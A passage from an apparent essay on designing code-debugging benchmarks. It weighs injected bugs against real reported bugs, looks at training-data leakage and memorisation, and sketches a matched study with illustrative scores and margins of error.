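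Wu and colleagues examined 30 problems that the leading entries consistently failed even though the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the model had looked in the wrong place. One of these needed a one-line change in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the model edited `_prepare_tzname_delta`. Fault localization, the skill Code.Debug is meant to isolate, was the most common obstacle in these real repairs.

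The best argument for injecting bugs is still that it reduces leakage, where models see the answers in training. A newly injected bug has no published fix, and if the answers leak later, the designer can insert new bugs in the same packages. A collector of real bugs has to wait for developers to make and fix mistakes, and each new set becomes less useful once newer models train on it.

Even when the bugs are newly injected, a model may have memorised the original source code. To avoid both memorised bugs and memorised code, a designer still needs packages released after the model's training ended.

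Injection can also become more realistic without losing this advantage. The model behind MegaBugFix learned from mistakes people had made, and keeping only edits that break a test gives each bug a symptom to report. But the developers' own tests would have caught those bugs before release. Users mostly report bugs that passed every test, and this kind of filter excludes them.

### A matched comparison

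A designer could measure how well injected bugs stand in for real ones in Code.Debug by adapting the design of Pearson and colleagues. The designer would collect real bugs that were reported and fixed after the model's training ended, and whose fixes each change one function. For each bug, the designer would make two versions of the package, one with the real bug and one with an injected bug in the same function. Both versions would have the same four options, prompt and length.

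Each version would appear once without a description of the problem and once with one. The description would be the user's report for the real bug and an account of the failure in the same style for the injected bug. If a model scored 90% on the injected bugs and 60% on the real ones without descriptions, and 92% and 85% with them, missing information would explain most of the original 30-point gap. The remaining 7 points would be a better estimate of how much harder the real bugs are. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on a difference between two scores of about 70% would be roughly ±7 points. Counting the pairs on which the model got only one version right would usually narrow that margin.

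This test would leave out bugs whose fixes change several functions, so it would probably still understate how hard real debugging is. It would also include some real bugs, such as the "GB" tax rate, that even an excellent reader could only guess at from the code without the report.
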